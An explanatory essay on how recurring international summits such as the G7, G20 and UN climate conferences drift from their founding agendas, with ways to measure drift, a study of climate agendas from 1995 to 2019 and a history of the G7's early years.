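# Why recurring international summits drift from their founding agenda

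## What a summit series is and who runs it

A summit series is a recurring meeting of national leaders or ministers that keeps the same name while the host changes. The best known are the G7 and the G20, where the leaders of large economies meet every year, and the United Nations climate conferences. Governments have also held series on narrower subjects, including four nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016, on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, and summits on artificial intelligence since 2023.

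The founders of a summit series usually have one problem in mind, and the founding agenda is that problem as they state it at or just before the first meeting. Later hosts may add subjects or give the original one less attention, and a lasting shift in either direction is drift. Drift is not always a mistake, since the original problem may fade while a worse one arises. Understanding drift requires knowing who sets the agenda for a summit and who must agree to the final text.

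### The yearly cycle

The year starts when a country takes the presidency, meaning it chairs the series for a period and usually hosts the summit. In the G7 the term runs from January to December, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The G7*. The G20 presidency changes hands around the start of December. The United States took over from South Africa on 1 December 2025, and on the same day the US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) announced three themes for the year: lighter regulation, energy supply and new technology. A G20 presidency consults the other members about the agenda but chooses the themes itself. In the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), many members called setting the agenda a prerogative of the chair and wanted it to stay one.

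Presidents and prime ministers don't have time to prepare a summit themselves, so each appoints a sherpa, an official who prepares the meeting and negotiates its text for them. The name comes from the Himalayan guides who get climbers to the top. The job is as old as the G7. The G7 Research Group's *Rambouillet Summit* lists the French president's sherpa at the first meeting as Raymond Barre, who became prime minister of France the following year.

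The working groups, one level below the sherpas, are made up of officials and each handle one subject between summits. The G20 sorts them into two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors run the finance track, which covers matters such as financial regulation and international tax, and they generally meet four times a year. The sherpas run the other track, which covers subjects ranging from agriculture to health. During South Africa's presidency, the G20's website listed 13 working groups in the sherpa track and eight groups and workstreams in the finance track. *The G20*, a guide from the South African think tank SAIIA, lists 15 in the sherpa track and seven in the finance track, and puts the year's total at more than 100 meetings of officials and policymakers. Before a working group meets, the presidency writes it an "issues note" setting out the business left over from earlier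 years and whatever the new chair wants to add. The group's discussions often end in a meeting of the ministers responsible, and the results go up to the sherpas.

A presidency can choose to run a leaner year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?* described American plans for 2026 with a more restricted agenda, a smaller guest list and no broader ministerial meetings. The year still ends much as usual. The sherpas meet for the last time in Miami from 10 to 12 December to settle what disagreements they can, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026). The leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort that belongs to the American president's family. The United States last hosted the G20 in 2009, according to Ceballos's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

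By the time the leaders sit down, officials have written most of what they will sign. The leaders mainly add conversation. Members told the South African G20 Presidency that the leaders' summits were the most valuable part of the process, and the sherpas wanted future hosts to leave more time for unscripted "sofa talks". Leaders also use the trip to meet privately. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first met in person as presidents alongside the 2022 G20 summit in Bali.

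The summit normally ends with a communiqué, a joint text issued by the participants, though some hosts prefer a grander title. The French proposed "declaration" for the G7's *Declaration of Rambouillet* (1975) because they felt it implied a greater commitment to action, according to an editorial note in an online archive of Margaret Thatcher's papers. G7 and G20 texts have no force in international law, so carrying them out depends on each government's will.

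The participants agree the text by consensus, meaning it passes only if no participant objects. Consensus is a little weaker than unanimity in the everyday sense, because nobody has to vote in favour. A government that dislikes a paragraph can let it through by staying silent, but any government, however small its country, can block the paragraph by objecting, even late in the negotiations.

Most series have no secretariat, meaning a permanent staff that serves the series whoever the host is, so there is no permanent office to receive the files when the chair passes on. In the G20, each presidency sets up a temporary secretariat for its term, and the main link between one year and the next is the troika, in which the past, present and next presidencies work together. According to GPFI, the G20's partnership on financial inclusion, the troika is there for transparency, fairness and continuity.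 In the G7, continuity has rested largely on the sherpas. The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol studied those who served between 1975 and 1991 for a chapter of Mourlon-Druol and Romero's *International Summitry and Global Governance*, and in its title he calls them "Less than a Permanent Secretariat, more than an ad-hoc Preparatory Group".

### Five series

The G7 began in November 1975, when the leaders of France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States met for three days at the château of Rambouillet, near Paris, after preparatory talks among their officials. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) describes the group as a French idea prompted by the first oil crisis. Canada joined in 1976, and the European Union's predecessor began to take part in 1977. Russia was a member from 1998 to 2014, and the group was called the G8 during those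 years, according to *About G7*, an introduction on an archive of G7 and G20 documents. The seven countries take the presidency in a fixed order, which Global Affairs Canada lists as France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada. The European Union attends but does not hold the presidency.

The G20 began after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, who first met in Berlin in December 1999. Germany hosted, but Canada's finance minister, Paul Martin, was the chair, so the host and the chair can be from different countries. In 2008, during a much larger financial crisis, heads of government began meeting as the G20's top level, and the finance ministers continued to meet below them. The members are 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. The 19 countries are divided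 into five groups, mostly by region, and the presidency moves from group to group. Brookings' *Strengthening cooperation for a changing world* (2025) points out that South Africa's turn in 2025 completed the round. All 19 countries have now hosted, and the American presidency begins a second cycle.

The climate conferences are held under a treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Governments adopted it in May 1992, it came into force in March 1994, and its members held their first conference in Berlin in March 1995. The conferences are called COPs, short for Conference of the Parties. The parties are the states that have joined the treaty, plus the European Union. The host role normally rotates among the five regional groups of the United Nations. The countries in the region whose turn it is agree on a candidate, and the conference accepts the offer. If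 nobody volunteers, the fallback is Bonn, where the secretariat is based, according to UNFCCC's *Conference of the Parties (COP)*.

President Barack Obama convened the first nuclear security summit in Washington in April 2010, and 47 countries attended. Three more followed, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, when the series ended. The AI summits are the newest of the five series. The British government held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. South Korea, France and India have hosted since.

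The founders of each series stated its purpose in a text. The G7's is the *Declaration of Rambouillet* (1975), and the G20's is the *Communiqué* (1999) from Berlin. For the climate conferences, it is Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*. The nuclear security summits have the Washington communiqué of 2010, and the AI summits have the Bletchley Declaration.

| Series | First meeting | Purpose, in the founders' words | Members | How the host is chosen | Permanent staff | Status in December 2026 |
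|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 1975 | "to overcome high unemployment, continuing inflation and serious energy problems" | Six countries at first, now seven, with the EU attending | Fixed order among the seven | None | Active; France holds the presidency, the United States is next |
| Climate conferences | 1995, under a treaty of 1992 | "stabilization of greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere" | More than 190 parties to the treaty | Rotation among five UN regions; Bonn if nobody offers | Secretariat in Bonn | Active; COP31 closed in November, Ethiopia hosts COP32 |
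| G20 | 1999 for finance ministers, 2008 for leaders | "promote co-operation to achieve stable and sustainable world economic growth" | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Rotation among five groups of countries | None | Active; leaders meet in Florida on 14 and 15 December |
| Nuclear security summits | 2010 | "strengthen nuclear security and reduce the threat of nuclear terrorism" | 47 countries at first, just over 50 later | A government volunteers | None | Ended in 2016 |
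| AI summits | 2023 | "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" | By invitation; 28 countries and the EU signed the first declaration | A government volunteers | None | Active; fourth summit held in New Delhi in February |

### Clubs and a treaty body

Unlike the climate conferences, the G7, the G20, the nuclear security summits and the AI summits are informal clubs. The South African G20 Presidency defined the G20's informality as "the absence of a charter, treaty, or permanent secretariat", and the description fits the other three as well. Of the 21 G20 members, 20 answered a survey for the same review, and 80% of those agreed that the present degree of informality was appropriate. They value informality because it lets a club respond quickly to a crisis. It also means that a club meets only as long as its members choose to, and that whoever sends the invitations has a large say in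 who comes.

A conference of the parties (COP) is the governing body of a treaty. Article 7 of the UNFCCC makes the conference the convention's "supreme body" and requires it to review how governments are carrying out the convention and to meet every year unless it decides otherwise. A state gets its seat by joining the treaty, so the host cannot exclude a government it finds awkward. Article 8 establishes a secretariat to arrange the sessions, handle the documents and help developing countries with their reports. Its staff stay in place when the presidency changes.

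Each COP elects its president at the opening session, by custom a minister of the host country (UNFCCC 2011). Fiji presided over COP23 in Bonn, however, and Chile over COP25 in Madrid (UNFCCC, *How COPs are organized*). Once elected, the president may not also represent his or her own country. At a G7 summit, by contrast, the leader in the chair also tries to get the best result for the host country.

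The president also has less control over the agenda. The conference works under draft rules of procedure, printed in the UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996). Under these rules, the secretariat drafts the agenda in agreement with the president, and any party may propose an item. Items that a session doesn't finish go on the next session's agenda automatically under Rule 16, unless the conference decides otherwise. In the G20, unfinished business carries over only if the new presidency is willing to write it into an issues note.

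Governments have never adopted these rules. The convention required them to do so at the first session in 1995, but they could not agree on rule 42, which covers voting. The 1996 draft has two versions of it in square brackets. In one, the parties try for consensus and may settle most matters by a two-thirds vote as a last resort. In the other, all matters of substance except money need consensus. The parties have never chosen between them, and at each conference they agree to apply the rest of the draft as if it were in force. As a result, they take all decisions by consensus, according to SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023), a study of the practice, adds that delegates have often understood consensus to mean that nobody voices opposition. A treaty body with a secretariat and some 190 members therefore makes decisions in the same way as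 a summit of seven leaders.

COP31, which Türkiye hosted in Antalya, is a recent example of how the rules and the lack of a vote combine. It closed on 22 November 2026, two days late. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that negotiators could not agree on the "Antalya Pact", which was to be the cover decision, a COP's overarching political text and the nearest thing it has to a communiqué. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, lists the decisions that the parties did adopt, including some on climate finance and adaptation. It also lists three items that they could not finish and that rule 16 therefore sends on to the next session. One is how the UNFCCC should take its decisions. According to Mersie's *COP30 reporters' notebook*, Ethiopia will host the next session. Unless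 the parties decide otherwise, the three items will be on its agenda whether or not the Ethiopian presidency wants them.

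## How to tell whether a series has drifted

People use "drift" for three different changes, any of which can happen without the others. Widening means a series takes on new subjects. Displacement means the founding subject loses time or priority. Adaptation means the work changes along with the founding problem.

The climate conferences have examples of all three. Their founding agenda comes down in practice to cutting emissions. In 2013 social issues such as gender began to appear on the agendas, and that was widening. Later in the decade the agendas had fewer entries on cutting emissions and more on reporting rules, which looks like displacement. The case for adaptation rests on "loss and damage", the harm that people can't avoid by preparing for it, which became an agenda item in 2011. Allan and Bhandary (2024), in *What's on the Agenda?*, a study of climate agendas from 1995 to 2019,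 link the newer subjects partly to the "ongoing failure to reduce emissions". Governments had not prevented the problem, so they had to deal with its results. (In climate talks the word adaptation has a meaning of its own, preparing for the effects of a hotter climate, for which "climate adaptation" is the clearer name.)

Widening doesn't take time from the founding subject as long as the members add enough meeting time for the new ones. Displacement can happen without any new subject, since a chair can give an old item little time while leaving the list unchanged. Adaptation is the hardest to judge. Members who follow their problem as it changes haven't left the founding agenda, so strictly speaking the series hasn't drifted, but their list of subjects may look just like that of a series that has. Any host who wants to add a favorite subject can also argue that the problem has changed, so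 the evidence for adaptation has to come from outside the series, such as temperature records for the climate conferences or unemployment figures for the G7.

### Six measures

Agenda items are the obvious first thing to check, because treaty bodies publish them and governments fight over them. *Guest post* (Allan and Bhandary, 2022), an article about their study, says that a place on the agenda gives a topic "procedural armour". But an agenda lists only what governments agreed to discuss. The climate conferences took a decision on gender in 2012 and one on the ocean in 2019 with no agenda item for either. At COP30 in 2025, the main decision grew out of the Brazilian presidency's consultations on four proposals for new items, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025).

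Working groups show where officials put their effort between summits, but they are hard to count. For South Africa's G20 year, the presidency's website and a think tank's guide gave different totals. The existence of a group also does not prove that any minister reads its papers.

The length of the communiqué is easy to track over decades, but it can change even when the agenda hasn't. Negotiators also add words to hide a disagreement, and a host who prefers a one-page statement can shorten the text without dropping any of the work.

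Counting commitments or decisions gives every promise the same weight. Negotiators went to COP31 with more than 100 agreements to settle, according to Carbon Brief's *Interactive* (2026). The conference presidency later announced agreement on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The Antalya Pact failed because of a dispute over fossil fuels, the main source of the emissions that the conferences exist to cut. A tally of 36 successes and one failure would be accurate but would mislead anyone asking about the founding agenda.

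Leaders' time is probably the closest measure of drift, because drift is about attention. It is also the hardest to get, because leaders talk in private and a published programme gives only the time set aside for each subject. For talks among officials, Allan and Bhandary suggest substitutes such as the hours that negotiating groups meet or the number of documents they produce. Sciences Po médialab's *Climate Negotiations Browser* is built from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports on the climate talks, split into sections with key phrases extracted from each. This method captures what delegates discussed and not just what the agenda listed, though it relies on what the reporters heard and thought worth writing down.

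The last measure is the members' own judgement. G20 members gave theirs in a survey for the group's 2025 review. Members know things that outsiders cannot count, but their interests may affect their judgement. In 2019 the African Group and China argued that governments were overlooking climate adaptation in favour of emissions and reporting. UNFCCC's *Options for reducing overlapping items on the provisional agendas* (2024) records one government's later complaint to the UN climate secretariat that finance had a disproportionate number of agenda items compared with subjects such as emissions.

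### A worked example: climate agendas from 1995 to 2019

Allan and Bhandary collected 218 agendas from the 11 bodies that had negotiated under the climate treaties. The bodies include the annual conference, two permanent advisory bodies and several temporary groups, such as the one that drafted the Paris Agreement of 2015. They counted sub-items, the smallest lines on an agenda. In 2000, for example, the scientific advisory body had an item called "Methodological Issues" with five parts, which count as five sub-items.

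A sub-item counts again each time it returns at a later session, and it counts on both agendas if the conference passes it down to an advisory body. This produced 4,783 entries. The researchers then grouped lines that differed slightly in wording but had the same substance, which left 502 distinct sub-items, not including procedural ones. They concede that others might have grouped the lines somewhat differently.

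Three people sorted the entries into 16 categories using a codebook, and one of the two project leaders checked all the coding. They sorted each sub-item by what it would have countries do. The Adaptation Fund, which appears 41 times, went under finance because delegates were negotiating how to run and pay for the fund, not how to prepare for a hotter climate. Agriculture went under "other" because governments disagree about whether it belongs with emissions or with climate adaptation.

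Nearly half of the entries (2,359) are procedural, such as electing officers and adopting the agenda. They take up about 11 of the 22 lines on an average agenda. Excluding them leaves 2,424 substantive entries.

| Subject | First on an agenda | Entries, 1995–2019 | Share of non-procedural entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules ("transparency") | 1995 | 538 | 22% |
| Cutting emissions ("mitigation") | 1995 | 534 | 22% |
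| Finance | 1995 | 266 | 11% |
| Side effects of climate policy ("response measures") | 1997 | 224 | 9% |
| Technology | 1995 | 161 | 7% |
| Capacity building | 1999 | 124 | 5% |
| Climate adaptation | 1999 | 116 | 5% |
| Loss and damage | 2011 | 28 | 1% |
| Social issues | 2013 | 21 | 1% |
| Six other categories | 1995–2000 | 412 | 17% |

Cutting emissions, the founding subject, therefore has 22% of the entries. Whether that is low depends on what else serves the founding purpose. Adding reporting rules brings the share to 44%, since they cover the national inventories of emissions, without which nobody could check whether a country had cut anything. On a stricter reading the share would drop well below 22%, because 37% of the recurring emissions sub-items concern carbon markets, 14% concern forests, and few deal directly with industry. Other readers want a smaller share for emissions. Boston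 University's *What's On the Agenda?*, a summary of the findings, concludes that the talks need "greater balance among issues".

There is clear evidence that the agenda widened, but when it did so depends on the measure. Of the 15 non-procedural categories, seven were on the agenda in 1995 and six more had joined them by 2000. Only two, loss and damage and social issues, came later. Allan and Bhandary nevertheless place the main broadening after 2007, when a conference in Bali opened the negotiations to a wider range of issues and many subjects that had been on the list for years began to generate more work.

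Detecting displacement requires yearly figures. Entries on cutting emissions fell from 40 in 2012 to 18 in 2019, while entries on reporting rules rose from 40 to 45. Starting from 2012 exaggerates the fall, because negotiators that year were both clearing up after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009 and starting on what became the Paris Agreement, and seven bodies were at work compared with five in 2019. Measured from 2013, emissions entries fell by a third, from 27 to 18, and reporting entries rose from 25 to 45. The ratio between the two depends less on the starting year. They were about level in 2012, 2013 and 2014, but by 2019 reporting rules had two and a half times as many entries. The main subjects on the list hardly changed over the same period, so the balance shifted without the agenda widening much.

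It is less clear that the founding subject suffered. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own plan for cutting emissions and the conferences don't negotiate the contents, so work that used to take place in the negotiating rooms now takes place in national capitals. Items also leave an agenda when the parties finish them, as happened with the rules for carbon markets at COP26 in 2021, so a falling count can be a sign of success. Conversely, each new round of national reports adds an item to the agenda even when everything is going well.

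### The item that recurs most

Counting agenda items can overstate how much attention a topic gets, because stalled items keep reappearing. Of the emissions sub-items in the database, 74% appear more than once, compared with 44% for reporting rules. The emissions sub-item that recurs most, on fuel burned by international aviation and shipping, has 38 entries, but Allan and Bhandary found no evidence of substantive discussion of it since 2005.

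The official record supports them. According to UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA*, a session-by-session history, governments worked on substantive questions until 2005, such as how to estimate and report these emissions. In May 2005 they failed to agree on substantial conclusions, and for the next two years they agreed only to continue at the following session. From 2008 to 2017 they mostly "noted" reports from the UN's aviation and shipping agencies, and since 2018 they have carried the item forward each time. At the November 2025 meeting, according to the aviation industry group ATAG, a few delegations spoke briefly, mostly about troubled talks at the shipping agency, and then everyone agreed to the procedural conclusion the chair proposed. The June 2026 conclusion is two sentences long, noting that the technical body "continued consideration of this matter" and will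 do so again at the next session (UNFCCC, 2026).

Governments have not ignored aviation and shipping. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 directed the richer countries to work on these emissions through the two agencies, which still report to each session. But the item has been a placeholder on the climate agenda for two decades, and a count of agenda items gives each reappearance the same weight as a week of hard bargaining over coal. Allan and Bhandary similarly warn that such a count treats a line on education as equal to a line on loss and damage, which takes far more negotiating time.

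### Newer figures

The database stops in 2019. The UNFCCC secretariat has since counted the items on the provisional agendas and found that the total rose from 1995 to 2023 by 50% for the governing bodies and 87% for the advisory bodies. Some of the increase is duplication, because the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement each added a governing body to the convention's original one. The average agenda of a governing body was therefore half as long in 2023 as in 1995. The secretariat did not sort the items by subject, so its figures are evidence about widening but not about displacement. It also counted the workshops and dialogues that earlier decisions require the conferences to hold. These compete with the negotiations for time, and their number reached a record 44 in 2023.

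Governments want shorter agendas, but the ways of shortening them would make later counts of agenda items harder to interpret. One is to merge related items under a broad heading. Another, set out in UNFCCC (2025), is to leave an item off the main conference's agenda while an advisory body is dealing with it. Climate adaptation would then disappear from the main agenda even though the work on it had not changed. Efficiency is itself a recurring agenda item, and governments discussed it again in June 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026).

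A summit's agenda can mislead readers about whether the series has drifted. UNFCCC's *Agenda as adopted* (2026), for COP31, has no heading that mentions cutting emissions. One directly relevant item, a review of whether the developed countries' original commitments are adequate, is among three that the parties "held in abeyance", meaning that they keep it on the list without discussing it. This page alone would give the impression that the conference had abandoned its purpose, but the Paris Agreement's governing body, which meets at the same time, has its own agenda. At a seminar reported by ecbi (2026), which brings climate negotiators together, the South African official Maesela Kekana described several separate streams of work on emissions and asked whether COP31 could combine them.

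The count would have missed the most important text on emissions at COP31. A late draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), reaffirmed the Paris temperature goals and expressed concern that warming would pass 1.5°C. Delegates received the final version, UNFCCC's *Antalya Pact* (2026), under the agenda item "Organization of work". The database classes that item as procedural, and procedural entries are removed before the comparison.

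### A test for any series

1. Copy out the purpose from the founding text and decide, before counting anything, which subjects serve it. In the climate case this choice alone doubles the founding subject's share.
2. Compare the subjects of the first meeting with those of several recent ones. A new subject that outlasts the presidency that introduced it, and the next one too, is evidence of widening. A subject that leaves with its host was only that host's interest.
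3. Follow the founding subject's share over several years, using two measures of different kinds, such as agenda entries and meeting hours. Leave out items that officials merely carry forward, and try more than one starting year. If the share falls on both measures, the subject is losing ground.
4. Find out where the lost work went. The members may have finished it, passed it to another body or given up on it. Where they passed it on, check that the other body is doing something with it.
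5. Look at the founding problem itself, using evidence from outside the series. If the problem has changed and the new subjects deal with its present form, the series has adapted. If the problem is much as it was and the members have turned to other things, the series has drifted.

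## Writing the founding mandate: the G7

Declassified American and British records show that the wording of the Rambouillet declaration of November 1975 took shape in letters, lunches and briefing papers. They also show that the founders had little intention of binding themselves or anyone else.

### What France wanted and what the others would accept

In April 1973 the finance ministers of the United States, Britain, France and West Germany met quietly in the White House library. They kept meeting, usually without papers or officials, and Japan joined them. Two of the ministers, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and Helmut Schmidt, became president of France and chancellor of West Germany in May 1974.

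Giscard wanted the summit to address exchange rates. Under the Bretton Woods system, governments had fixed their currencies against the dollar until 1971, and central banks had bought and sold currency to hold the rate. France wanted to return to fixed rates. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *The G7 summits*, a guide to the declassified files, traces the first public proposal for a summit to July 1975, when Giscard told American journalists that the West could not recover without stable currencies. According to an American official quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that month's diplomacy, Giscard saw French recovery as "inextricably linked" to monetary reform, while Schmidt wanted the United States to lead a coordinated economic expansion.

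The two men did agree that leaders should deal with the crisis themselves. On 27 July, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Schmidt passed on Giscard's argument to President Gerald Ford. Giscard reasoned that Western leaders would get together and act in a political or military crisis, but because this crisis was economic, "we leave it to our Finance Ministers", and five more years of that would end in political disaster.

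Four days later Ford, Giscard, Schmidt and the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, had lunch at the British embassy in Helsinki. According to the historian Basosi, they agreed to hold a small meeting on the economic problems of the capitalist world. That was already much broader than exchange rates. The British, Germans and Americans did not much like fixed rates and would attend only if the agenda was wider.

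By late October the agenda had six topics, and the White House draft in *Agenda for Paris Economic Summit* (Scowcroft, 1975) gave each leader one to introduce. Schmidt had the economic outlook, Takeo Miki of Japan had trade, Giscard had monetary issues, Wilson had the developing countries, Ford had energy and Aldo Moro of Italy had trade with the communist countries. *The Rambouillet conference* (Griffiths, 1975), published in *The Spectator* as the leaders gathered, attributed the extra subjects to American influence, but they were also needed to get six governments to attend.

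American officials then tried to limit the time spent on monetary issues, the host's subject. Ford's briefing papers, filed in the same folder as the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Presidential Statement to the Press* (1975), recommended discussing trade first. If the monetary talk became ideological or technical, Ford could propose to "remand the problem to the Finance Ministers and their Deputies".

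France secured one paragraph on exchange rates in the fifteen-paragraph declaration. In it the leaders promised to work for "greater stability" and committed their monetary authorities to countering disorderly markets and erratic swings in exchange rates, but they did not promise fixed rates. The sentence closest to a mandate, in which the leaders of the future G7 declared themselves determined to overcome unemployment, inflation and energy problems, did not mention exchange rates.

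The summit nearly produced no text. *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)* reports that, days beforehand, the British and French emissaries would have preferred a single spokesman to sum up, while the Japanese argued for an agreed statement. The leaders finished the drafting themselves on the last morning. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Hormats, 1975), the American notes, records that Giscard ended the session five minutes before lunch.

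The founding declaration was worded loosely enough to admit subjects beyond economics, since its drafters were not writing a constitution. Its opening paragraph covers economic problems and their "human, social and political implications". The second bases the meeting on shared democratic beliefs, and the tenth describes trade with the communist countries as a welcome contribution to détente. Ford told the other leaders that the summit dealt with economic questions but arose more fundamentally from common values. A later host could have cited any of these statements to justify discussing missiles.

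### Nobody planned a series

The declaration ends with a promise to cooperate through existing institutions and does not mention another summit. In *Initiatives for International Summit*, the American official Evers (1975) had expected the French to try to make such meetings permanent, but Giscard's later conduct suggests otherwise. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation found no sign in the files that anyone intended an annual event, and reports that the participants concluded they should not "institutionalise" these summits.

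In April 1976 Henry Kissinger, the U.S. secretary of state, proposed holding a second summit in June. European leaders immediately suspected that Ford wanted it to help him in the November presidential election. James Callaghan, Britain's new prime minister, said he would come "but without enthusiasm". Giscard was slow to agree. According to the U.S. State Department, he tried to keep Italy and Canada out. Ford's note of their telephone call records that Giscard accepted Canada only if nobody made a "commitment for future meetings". He also wanted a communiqué that did not suggest the summit would become a regular event.

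Less than six months after that summit, which the Americans held in Puerto Rico, Giscard called for a third. *Summit call* (1976), a short report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports that he proposed holding it by the middle of 1977. Jimmy Carter had beaten Ford by then, and European leaders were eager to meet the new president. The leaders met in London in May 1977.

So the series grew out of separate decisions, each made for short-term reasons, and the governments never agreed what the meetings were for. Ford's advisers had already described the purpose more loosely for Puerto Rico. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers (Greenspan)*, Greenspan and Scowcroft wrote that the purpose of that summit was to discuss "a number of issues of common concern", a phrase that could cover any topic.

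### Foreign policy takes one day of the two

The summits took up political issues early, at first outside the official agenda. In Puerto Rico the Americans, British, French and Germans met separately to discuss Italy, where they feared the Communist Party would enter the government. They said the meeting was about Berlin, but nobody believed them, including the Italians. In London the Carter administration wanted human rights, arms sales and nuclear proliferation on the main agenda. This annoyed the French and Germans, but the leaders discussed proliferation at some length and agreed to disagree.

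From the start, France wanted the summit to cover only economics, according to Kirton's *The Seven-Power Summit as a New Security Institution*. It held out because it was one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and one of the four powers with a say over Berlin, and it did not want to share either privilege with Japan, Italy and Canada. When security did need discussing, Giscard invited the American, British and West German leaders to the French island of Guadeloupe in January 1979 and left the other three out.

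Kirton, a Canadian political scientist, traced the change through the separate statements the leaders issued on particular subjects. Rambouillet produced only the economic declaration. The leaders added air hijacking in 1978, refugees from Indochina in 1979, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the taking of diplomats as hostages in 1980. By 1981 they were issuing a general political statement. Kirton admits that such statements are an imperfect guide to what leaders discussed. They probably exaggerate the change, since governments can add a statement on hijacking without discussing economics any less. Garavoglia (1994) dates the end of the almost wholly economic summits to 1979.

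The leaders' use of their time is better evidence. The British diplomat Nicholas Bayne and the American political scientist Robert Putnam report in *The G-7 Summit Comes of Age* that in the early 1980s the leaders went from discussing foreign policy on the margins to giving it a formal agenda and one of the two available days. They were then spending half their time on a subject that the founding sentence omits.

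President Ronald Reagan hosted the May 1983 summit at Williamsburg, Virginia. A week beforehand Giscard, by then out of office, urged the leaders in *Le Monde* to return to exchange-rate stability and consider a new Bretton Woods conference. His article, *For a useful summit* (Giscard d'Estaing, 1983), reads like a founder's reminder. At dinner on the first evening, Reagan instead raised the American plan to station new medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe in answer to Soviet ones. The leaders agreed that their foreign ministers should draft a statement of support. The next morning, according to the diary published by the Reagan Foundation (1983), President François Mitterrand of France and Pierre Trudeau of Canada objected "out of the blue".

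The leaders still issued a statement that evening. They confirmed that deployment would begin at the end of 1983 if the talks with Moscow failed, and called the security of their countries "indivisible", a word that included Japan, which was not in NATO. According to the text kept by the G7 Information Centre, they also rejected any attempt to count the French and British nuclear forces in the negotiations, which suited France. The need for consensus had given Mitterrand some influence over the wording, but he could not stop the host from raising the subject at dinner.

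The Tokyo summit of May 1986 came three weeks after American aircraft bombed Libya and about a week after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. A collection from IAI (1987), an Italian institute of international affairs, lists among the summit's documents a statement on terrorism and another on Chernobyl, a subject nobody could have put on an agenda a month earlier.

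### The economy goes back to the finance ministers

The 1978 Bonn summit came closest to the founders' purpose. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by up to 1% of national output, and in return the United States promised to discourage energy use by letting its oil prices rise to world levels by 1980. Only heads of government could easily have exchanged a budget commitment for a change in energy policy. After the second oil shock, the governments turned to fighting inflation, which required less of this kind of bargaining.

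Serving finance ministers gradually recovered their authority, a change Bayne and Putnam connect to the departure of the two former finance ministers who had started the summits. In September 1985 the Group of Five, the successor to the library meetings, appeared in public for the first time and announced measures to bring down the dollar.

The leaders made the arrangement official at the 1986 Tokyo summit. In their economic declaration (Reagan Library, 1986), they asked finance ministers and central bankers to carry out "multilateral surveillance", comparing one another's policies and agreeing on remedies when an economy went off course. They also asked the Group of Five to include Canada and Italy in monetary matters, and told the ministers to report to the next summit. The *Statement of the Group of Seven Finance Ministers* of 27 September (G7 Information Centre, 1986) records the first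 such exercise.

Giscard had called the summit eleven years earlier because leaders were leaving the economy to their finance ministers. Before the first summit opened, American officials had wanted to send the monetary question back to those ministers. The leaders now sent economic coordination as a whole back to them.

This is a mild and orderly form of displacement, because the subject went to people who worked on it between summits and whose meetings included the IMF's managing director. By 1986, two of the three troubles named at Rambouillet had eased, as inflation had fallen from its peak and the price of oil had collapsed. But the third, unemployment, had got worse while the leaders' attention was moving elsewhere. In 1975 Schmidt had worried about slightly more than one million unemployed West Germans, and by 1986 there were more than two million.

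### Leaders, events and the missing charter

By the Williamsburg summit, none of the six leaders who met at Rambouillet was still in office. Reagan, Mitterrand and the German chancellor Helmut Kohl had replaced Carter, Giscard and Schmidt, and Reagan was mainly interested in the Soviet Union. At the 1981 and 1982 summits he pressed the Europeans to stop helping to build pipelines for Soviet gas, and the quarrel at times overshadowed everything else. The change of leaders explains much of the pace of the drift but not how it began, because the statements on hijacking, refugees and Afghanistan all date from the years when Carter, Giscard and Schmidt were in office. France kept its objection under Mitterrand, although he and Giscard came from rival parties.

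Kirton gives more weight to events, and says the summit grew into a security body above all because of "the unprecedented shocks of new challenges". The dates support this for Afghanistan, the hostages and Chernobyl, but less well for drugs and AIDS, on which the leaders issued statements in 1987, since neither problem had appeared suddenly. Shocks also don't explain why an economic summit dealt with them when NATO and the UN existed. Part of Kirton's answer is that the summit grew fastest where established bodies were weakest, as on terrorism and refugees. Convenience surely mattered too, since the seven leaders were already due to meet with the world's press in attendance.

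The G7 had no charter, which made all this easy. Ostry's *Summitry* calls the development of economic coordination "creative ad hocery", and the phrase also fits the politics. No rule defined what a summit could discuss, so a host could add a new subject without changing any rules. France, which wanted the old limit, had to win the argument again every year, against a different host each time.

### Would tighter wording have held?

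A stricter mandate would not necessarily have kept the G7 to its founding agenda. The climate convention is a good comparison because its mandate is about as strict as diplomatic mandates get. Its "ultimate objective" in Article 2, which also applies to any later legal instrument under the treaty, is to stabilize greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. This should happen soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to remain secure and economic development to continue sustainably. The objective refers to a physical quantity that scientists can measure, and it is hard to change. An amendment needs consensus or, as a last resort, three-quarters of the parties voting, and then ratification by three-quarters of all the parties.

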